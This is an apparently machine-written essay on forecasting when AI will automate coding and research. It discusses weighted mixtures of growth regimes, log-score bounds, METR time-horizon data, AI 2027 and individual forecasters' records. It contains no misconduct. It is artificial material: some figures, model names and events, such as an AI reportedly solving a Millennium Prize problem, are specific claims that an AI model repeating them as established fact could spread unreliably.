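Forecasters can also reduce the effect of the regime by extrapolating a measure that is closer to its threshold, such as the coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's simple version needs 4.2 doublings of uplift minus 1, compared with 16.3 doublings for Lifland's time-horizon forecast. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, the wait would shrink by 43% for the time horizon but by only 12% for uplift, which is less than three months at Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time.

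The required level of uplift also matters less. In the median case of the group's full model, uplift is 32 times when the automated coder arrives. Using that figure instead of Kokotajlo's 20 adds less than four months.

Much of the uncertainty then comes from the present level of uplift. Kokotajlo's median was 2 times, but he treated 1.04 times as a rough lower bound, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward. Reaching 20 from 1.04 takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months instead of 21. That is an extreme case, but better studies of programmers could settle the present level of uplift much sooner than anyone could measure d.

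Kwa's simpler model, in a February 2026 note for METR, has no choice of growth regime. It excludes superexponential growth in the time horizon and treats the automated share of AI research as an S-curve in effective compute. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Delays come mainly from stronger diminishing returns to software research and slower conversion of ability into automation, while the other inputs have modest effects.

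The median moves only to 2034 even with diminishing returns near the top of Kwa's range. The conversion rate alone would push the median into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation required more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

These dates seem stable, but they apply only if progress doesn't plateau and nobody deliberately slows it. Kwa states this condition when he says that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036. A forecaster who gives a plateau a 15% chance still has to include that chance in the overall forecast. One commenter also thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040.

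### Which outputs are steady

The probability of arrival by a fixed date can't change by more than the weight that moves, because its rate of change with respect to that weight, F₁(t) − F₂(t), is always between −1 and 1. A forecast date, such as the median, has no such limit. In the three-regime example, moving ten points of weight from acceleration to continuation lowers the chance of arrival before 2028 by 1.6 points, from 7.2% to 5.6%. It lowers the chance before 2031 by nine points and the chance before 2035 by only one. Near-term probabilities change little because there is little time for arrival even under acceleration.

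Lifland's own May 2025 revision of the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic shows a similar pattern in the percentiles, although he changed much more than the weights:

| Lifland's superhuman coder forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model, April 2025 | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Simpler model, May 2025 | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
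| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |

In the simpler model, the 10th percentile moved by six months, the median by 18 months and the 90th percentile by 13 years. Forecasters also agree more about early dates than late ones. In the overall forecasts of April 2025, the 10th percentiles were 2026 for Lifland and Jurkovic and 2027 for the FutureSearch group. The medians ranged from 2028 to 2033, and the 90th percentiles from 2040 to beyond 2050.

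Some of this steadiness comes from measuring the shifts in years. The 10th percentile was only six months away in April 2025, so it couldn't move much earlier, and a delay of six months doubled the wait. The wait for the 90th percentile also roughly doubled, so the early date was no steadier than the late one in proportion. Similarly, the fall in probability from 7.2% to 5.6% is only 1.6 percentage points, but it removes more than a fifth of the near-term risk.

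Whether to measure the difference between forecasts in years or as a ratio depends on the use. A commenter on the August 2026 update noticed that the ratio between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's waiting times had grown over the past couple of years. Lifland replied that medians of one day and ten days differ tenfold but would call for much the same actions. He didn't think years alone were right either, because a one-year difference matters more when the event is close than when it is a decade away.

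Correcting errors in the model can also change near-term probabilities a lot. The fixes described in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 by about 25 percentage points. To get the same result without changing each regime's distribution, a forecaster would have to shift at least 25 percentage points of weight between regimes. Although the end of 2027 was near in calendar time, it was also close to the original median, where probabilities are most sensitive. Most of the accelerating runs had reached a superhuman coder by then, but many of the others hadn't.

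Late percentiles become even less steady when forecasts move later. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that it could grow if timelines turned out longer. The remaining probability would then be spread over more years, in which compute and the research workforce would be growing more slowly.

### Reporting the dependence on weights

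A forecaster can make a forecast less dependent on their own weights by publishing the regimes separately. Because the mixture is a weighted sum, readers can then replace the weights without rerunning the model. For the three-regime example, the forecaster would publish the middle three columns:

| Arrival before | Acceleration | Continuation | Plateau | Forecaster (45/45/10) | A reader with 30/50/20 |
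|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| 2031 | 98% | 9% | 0% | 48% | 34% |
| 2035 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 86% | 75% |

Probabilities by fixed dates are also more useful than medians for many decisions. In the response to titotal, Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school. A 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives during the degree might be low enough that the person would go anyway. For that part of the decision, it makes no difference whether the median is 2035 or 2045.

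A median is still a useful summary, but forecasters should report it with the medians that other reasonable weights would give. In the example, "2031, or between 2030 and 2032 if the weight on acceleration changes by ten points" is more informative than "spring 2031". Another critic of AI 2027's precision similarly proposed reporting a range of medians whenever the forecaster has no good reason to prefer one value within it. When calculating the range, forecasters should also change inputs together if they depend on each other, as Kokotajlo's worry about the required horizon suggests.

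Reporting the chance that AI hasn't arrived by some distant date is a safer way to describe the upper tail than giving a 90th percentile, and the forecaster should say how much of that chance is the probability that it never arrives. The AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but says it wouldn't confidently extrapolate the time-horizon trend for thirty years. A 90th percentile of 2062 or 2085 therefore depends on the part of the model that the project trusts least. A forecast of "15% not by 2050, including 8% never" would show that doubt more clearly than either year.

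## Whether mixing guards against both errors

A forecast can be sensitive to its weights and still be accurate, so the case for mixing depends on how well mixtures score. The best general argument uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Under this score, a mixture of regimes can score worse than the regime that turns out best by at most an amount that depends only on that regime's weight.

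### The log-score guarantee

Let x stand for everything the forecaster later observes, fₖ(x) for the probability that regime k gave to it, and wₖ for that regime's weight. For any regime j,

Σ wₖ · fₖ(x) ≥ wⱼ · fⱼ(x)

log Σ wₖ · fₖ(x) ≥ log fⱼ(x) − log(1/wⱼ)

The first line holds because the sum includes wⱼ · fⱼ(x) and none of the other terms can be negative. Taking logarithms gives the second line. Its left side is the mixture's score, so the mixture scores at most log(1/wⱼ) below regime j. With natural logarithms, the limits are:

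| Weight on the best regime | Most the mixture can lose to it | Probability the mixture gives, as a share of the regime's |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 | at least 45% |
| 10% | 2.3 | at least 10% |
| 1% | 4.6 | at least 1% |
| 0% | no limit | possibly none |

Because x can be a series of many readings, the limit applies to the whole record as long as the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each reading. A forecaster who returns to the original weights every time can lose up to log(1/w) on every reading.

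Mixing can prevent most of the loss from committing to the wrong curve. Suppose growth follows an S-curve, the forecaster has the ceiling right, and readings have an error of half a doubling. Four readings arrive, when the exponential stands at half, one, two and four times the ceiling. On average, a forecaster who had committed to the exponential would finish about 18.5 points behind one who had committed to the S-curve. A forecaster who had put 10% on the S-curve and 90% on the exponential would finish at most 2.3 points behind. If the exponential had been right instead, this mixture would have finished at most 0.1 points behind the exponential alone.

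A mixture that updates its weights can't score better than its best regime over the same record, because the probability it gives the record is an average of the regimes' probabilities, which can't exceed the largest of them. Mixing therefore helps only a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which regime is best.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit compares the mixture only with its own regimes, so it doesn't show how close the mixture is to the truth. If every regime assigns an outcome a probability below 4%, the mixture does too, whatever the weights.

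Something close to this happened in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic, but a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under each of their August distributions. Any weighting of those distributions would also have put the chance below 4%, and so would have lost at least 3.2 points if the estimate is right. The estimate is uncertain, though. 凤凰网 reports that the public version of METR's assessment omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

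The weight in the formula also applies to a specific curve, not to a label such as "plateau". A forecaster who splits 20% equally among four ceilings puts 5% on each, so the limit for the right one is 3.0 rather than the 1.6 that a 20% weight would give. If none of the four is close to the true ceiling, even the best may score badly.

The guarantee also doesn't cover medians. A mixture's median always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its regimes, so if every regime's median is too late, the mixture's is too. Forecasters who publish only a median also leave out the probability that the guarantee depends on.

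### Too little change in a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides scored evidence of how people forecast AI without a formal mixture. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and the two groups gave these probabilities to the results that occurred:

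| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Total log loss* | *10.4* | *6.2* |

The last row adds up the log losses on the group figures, so it doesn't describe any one forecaster. An equal mixture of the two groups with fixed weights would have lost 7.8 points. If the weights had shifted toward the experts as results came in, the mixture would have lost 6.9 points. That is 0.7 more than the experts alone lost, and this difference is just within the limit of log 2.

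These results look like status-quo anchoring, but participants in the same tournament expected too much change on some other questions. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

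Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A "no change" rule can have the best overall score in a tournament and still predict AI benchmarks very badly.

### Whether explicit regimes would have helped

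Whether explicit regimes would have helped the superforecasters can only be inferred, because the tournament scored forecasts of outcomes, not the weights behind them. Suppose a typical benchmark result had a 5% chance if AI progress kept its old pace and a 60% chance if it sped up. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% on the four results then implies a weight of about 9% on faster progress, and the experts' average of 24.6% implies about 36%. A forecaster who had to write down a 9% chance that progress speeds up might have noticed that it was low, or might have thought it was right and made the same forecast.

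A small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gives some evidence on this. It asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, experts gave a median of 20.5% and superforecasters gave 18%.

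Spelling out the condition removed most of the gap, which suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would get that far. But the question told them to assume it would. In a real mixture, the superforecasters would have had to weight that condition themselves, and they could have anchored when choosing the weight instead. Other conditions had different effects. Both groups thought that AI beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would tell them little, while assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers left some superforecasters much more skeptical than the expert group. With so few participants, the medians could easily move.

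Members of the LEAP panel answered a question about three named scenarios, but most still underestimated how fast METR's time horizon would grow. According to Todd, who is on the panel, most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Answering a question about the scenarios evidently didn't lead forecasters to use them when answering the next one.

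Todd's own errors are better evidence for using explicit regimes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before then.

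A mixture is meant to avoid compromise curves, such as a point halfway between two trends. With explicit weights, Todd would have kept a substantial probability on the faster trend, even if his median had stayed in the middle. That would have improved his score, but not necessarily his headline number. Weighting the two trends also wouldn't have been enough for every result, since he says he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, and by his account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

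### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra based her predictions for 2026 on trends rather than on current levels. Her January post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also reviewed her forecasts for 2025. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected the leading companies to make about $17 billion a year, and the forecast resolved at $30.5 billion. Her only benchmark forecast that was too low was for FrontierMath. A week after she made it, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%.

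Cotra's time-horizon forecast had a median of 24 hours and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. It can be compared with an explicit mixture of the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Growth from there at METR's old doubling time of 207 days would give a horizon of about 18 hours by the end of 2026. A doubling time of 109 days, METR's estimate at the time for models since 2024, would give about 62 hours. Weighting the two trends equally, with an error of half a doubling around each, gives a chance of about 45% that the horizon exceeds 40 hours. Cotra's 20% corresponds to a weight of only about a fifth on the faster trend.

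She gave up that median in March, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She thought METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too noisy to take literally, but pointed out that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In January she had estimated a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had then persuaded her that this was a bit high, but in March she returned to it. She wrote that, for the first time, she knew of no solid trend that could rule out such automation by then.

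Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index simply extended the existing trend. The top score was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median for the end of 2026 was 169, with no range. The index was still close to that trend in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, but then it rose faster. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, seven weeks before her deadline. That is five points above her median, or about four months of growth at the old rate.

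A change of scale could have produced some of that gap. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and says it may revisit these reference points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still has a score of exactly 130 in a table that includes Claude Fable 5, so Epoch hadn't changed that reference point by June. It could have changed GPT-5's score, though, and adding new benchmarks can change a model's estimated score even when neither reference point changes. Even so, a five-point overshoot fits the other evidence of faster growth in 2026.

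Cotra's two forecasts also implied different rates of progress. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Her expected gain of 15 points would therefore mean three doublings, or a horizon of about 39 hours, compared with her median forecast of 24 hours. Extending the index's trend produced a more aggressive forecast than adjusting the time-horizon trend upward. A forecaster who checks regimes on two measures can catch this kind of inconsistency before results arrive.

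A higher score on the index doesn't show how much AI can do at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Someone who had predicted slow progress toward that standard could have been right in the same month that Cotra's forecast for the index proved too low.

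### AI 2027 and the pace that followed

Readers can easily mistake the AI 2027 scenario for the mixture behind it. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was the year they considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but that their medians were somewhat later. Their own distributions therefore implied that progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

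The 65% pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025 depends on how they combined their predictions. Averages over categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors didn't want to count so heavily. The pace also varied between predictions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

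Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It ran at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph that the group had shared, which didn't come from the model. On this measure, progress was therefore either about on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which line it is compared with.

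At 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would come in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after the authors allow for slower growth in compute and staff. Both dates fall between the medians of Lifland's two original models, August 2027 and December 2028. This is encouraging for the mixture, but it only compares projections, because the milestone hasn't happened.

This grading compares events with a single fast path. Testing the mixture means scoring it beside each of its own regimes, and the time horizon allows a crude version. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The table starts Lifland's three curves at 15 minutes in March 2025, with his median doubling time of 4.5 months and no help from AI with research. It assumes an error of half a doubling:

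| Regime | Lifland's weight | Horizon in April 2026 | Mixture's score compared with this regime | Weight after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 45% | 2.4 hours | 0.4 lower | 67% |
| Exponential | 45% | 1.9 hours | 0.4 higher | 30% |
| Slowing | 10% | 1.6 hours | 1.2 higher | 3% |

The mixture met the guarantee, scoring less than 0.8 worse than the best regime and better than the other two. But all three curves were too low. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would have reached almost exactly the measured horizon, so the reading doesn't show that growth was accelerating. In the actual AI 2027 model, each regime had a wide range of doubling times, which would make the differences between their scores much smaller. METR had also changed its tasks since the 15-minute starting point, so a single reading like this can illustrate the method but can't validate the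 weights.

### How each error can return

Putting too much weight on a plateau can bring back status-quo anchoring. If a forecaster gives 50% or more to a ceiling close to the current level, the median stays there however steep the other regimes are. A smaller weight can be similarly harmful if the forecaster never reduces it in response to data. Suppose someone gives 30% each January to growth stopping at that month's level, and growth continues every year. The forecaster loses log(1/0.7), or about 0.36 points, each year, and 1.8 points over five years. A forecaster who had put the 30% on a single ceiling and updated it would have lost at most 0.36 points in total.

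The first forecaster differs in raising the ceiling each time the horizon passes it, which creates a new hypothesis with a fresh 30%. This is legitimate if the forecaster believes that growth has a 30% chance of stopping in any given year. But that belief implies that growth has only about a 17% chance of lasting five years, which can be tested, and the forecaster should lower the yearly chance of stopping as growth continues.

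Mixing regimes doesn't guard against naive extrapolation when they all share the same inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic used one range of doubling times for all three curves. If the true doubling time had been nine months instead of 4.5, every curve would have taken twice as long to reach the threshold, and reweighting them couldn't have corrected that. Nor can reweighting correct an error in METR's tasks that inflates every horizon. Moss's four curves bend differently after the last data point, but all pass through the same data points.

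Agreement between methods can hide this problem. The three methods that gave similar dates for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* all fed into the same larger model, and less than three months later the November evidence differed from that model's predictions. A mixture protects a forecaster only if it includes some regimes that could be right when the shared inputs are wrong.

Equal weights don't avoid either error, although they look neutral. For a forecaster in Cotra's position in January 2026, four regimes might give year-end horizons of 5 hours for a stall, 10 for a slowdown, 18 for the old trend and 62 for the faster one. Equal weights would put the median between 10 and 18 hours, below the old trend, and give only 25% to the faster growth that had already begun. Replacing the slowdown with a second kind of acceleration would put the median between 18 and 62 hours.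 As with partition dependence in surveys, the forecast depends heavily on which regimes are listed.

Giving the best-supported regime nearly all the weight is risky for the opposite reason. A forecaster who puts 98% on acceleration and 2% on a single rival can lose up to 3.9 points if the rival is right. With an 80/20 split, they can lose at most 1.6 points, and they score only about 0.2 points worse than the 98% forecast if acceleration is right.

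### Evidence from energy and forecasting competitions

AI's record is too short to test these choices often, so evidence from older technologies is useful. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared probability forecasts made in past years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from statistical models that extended past cost declines. Actual costs fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the models' forecasts much more often than those of the experts' forecasts, and the models' medians were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

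This supports starting from trends rather than from expert judgment alone. It also shows the limit of combining the two, because when both medians are too high, so is the median of any mixture. A mixture could still have scored better than the experts by spreading its probability more widely. Centering the forecast correctly would have required giving enough weight to a regime in which costs fell faster than before. Meng and colleagues thought policy and market changes across the energy sector had probably caused the faster progress.

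Forecasters in the tournament made the opposite error on hydrogen and carbon capture, where they expected too much progress. Young technologies with little deployment may behave differently from those with decades of falling costs. Neither result shows whether AI forecasts should lean towards faster or slower growth than the trend, but together they justify giving some weight to both.

Studies of combined forecasts are more favorable to mixing. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of its participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, although even this median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

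Most of that benefit comes from averaging out separate mistakes, which works for several estimates of the same quantity but not for different growth patterns. The competition results are therefore better evidence for combining estimates of the current doubling time than for giving a plateau any particular weight.

Forecasters who have thousands of data series can also learn how often a method fails and adjust its weight. But the METR time horizon is a single series, and readings from successive models share the same tasks and training methods. To build a useful record, forecasters would need to publish probabilities for the next year's horizon under each regime and under the mixture, then score them all when METR releases its measurements.
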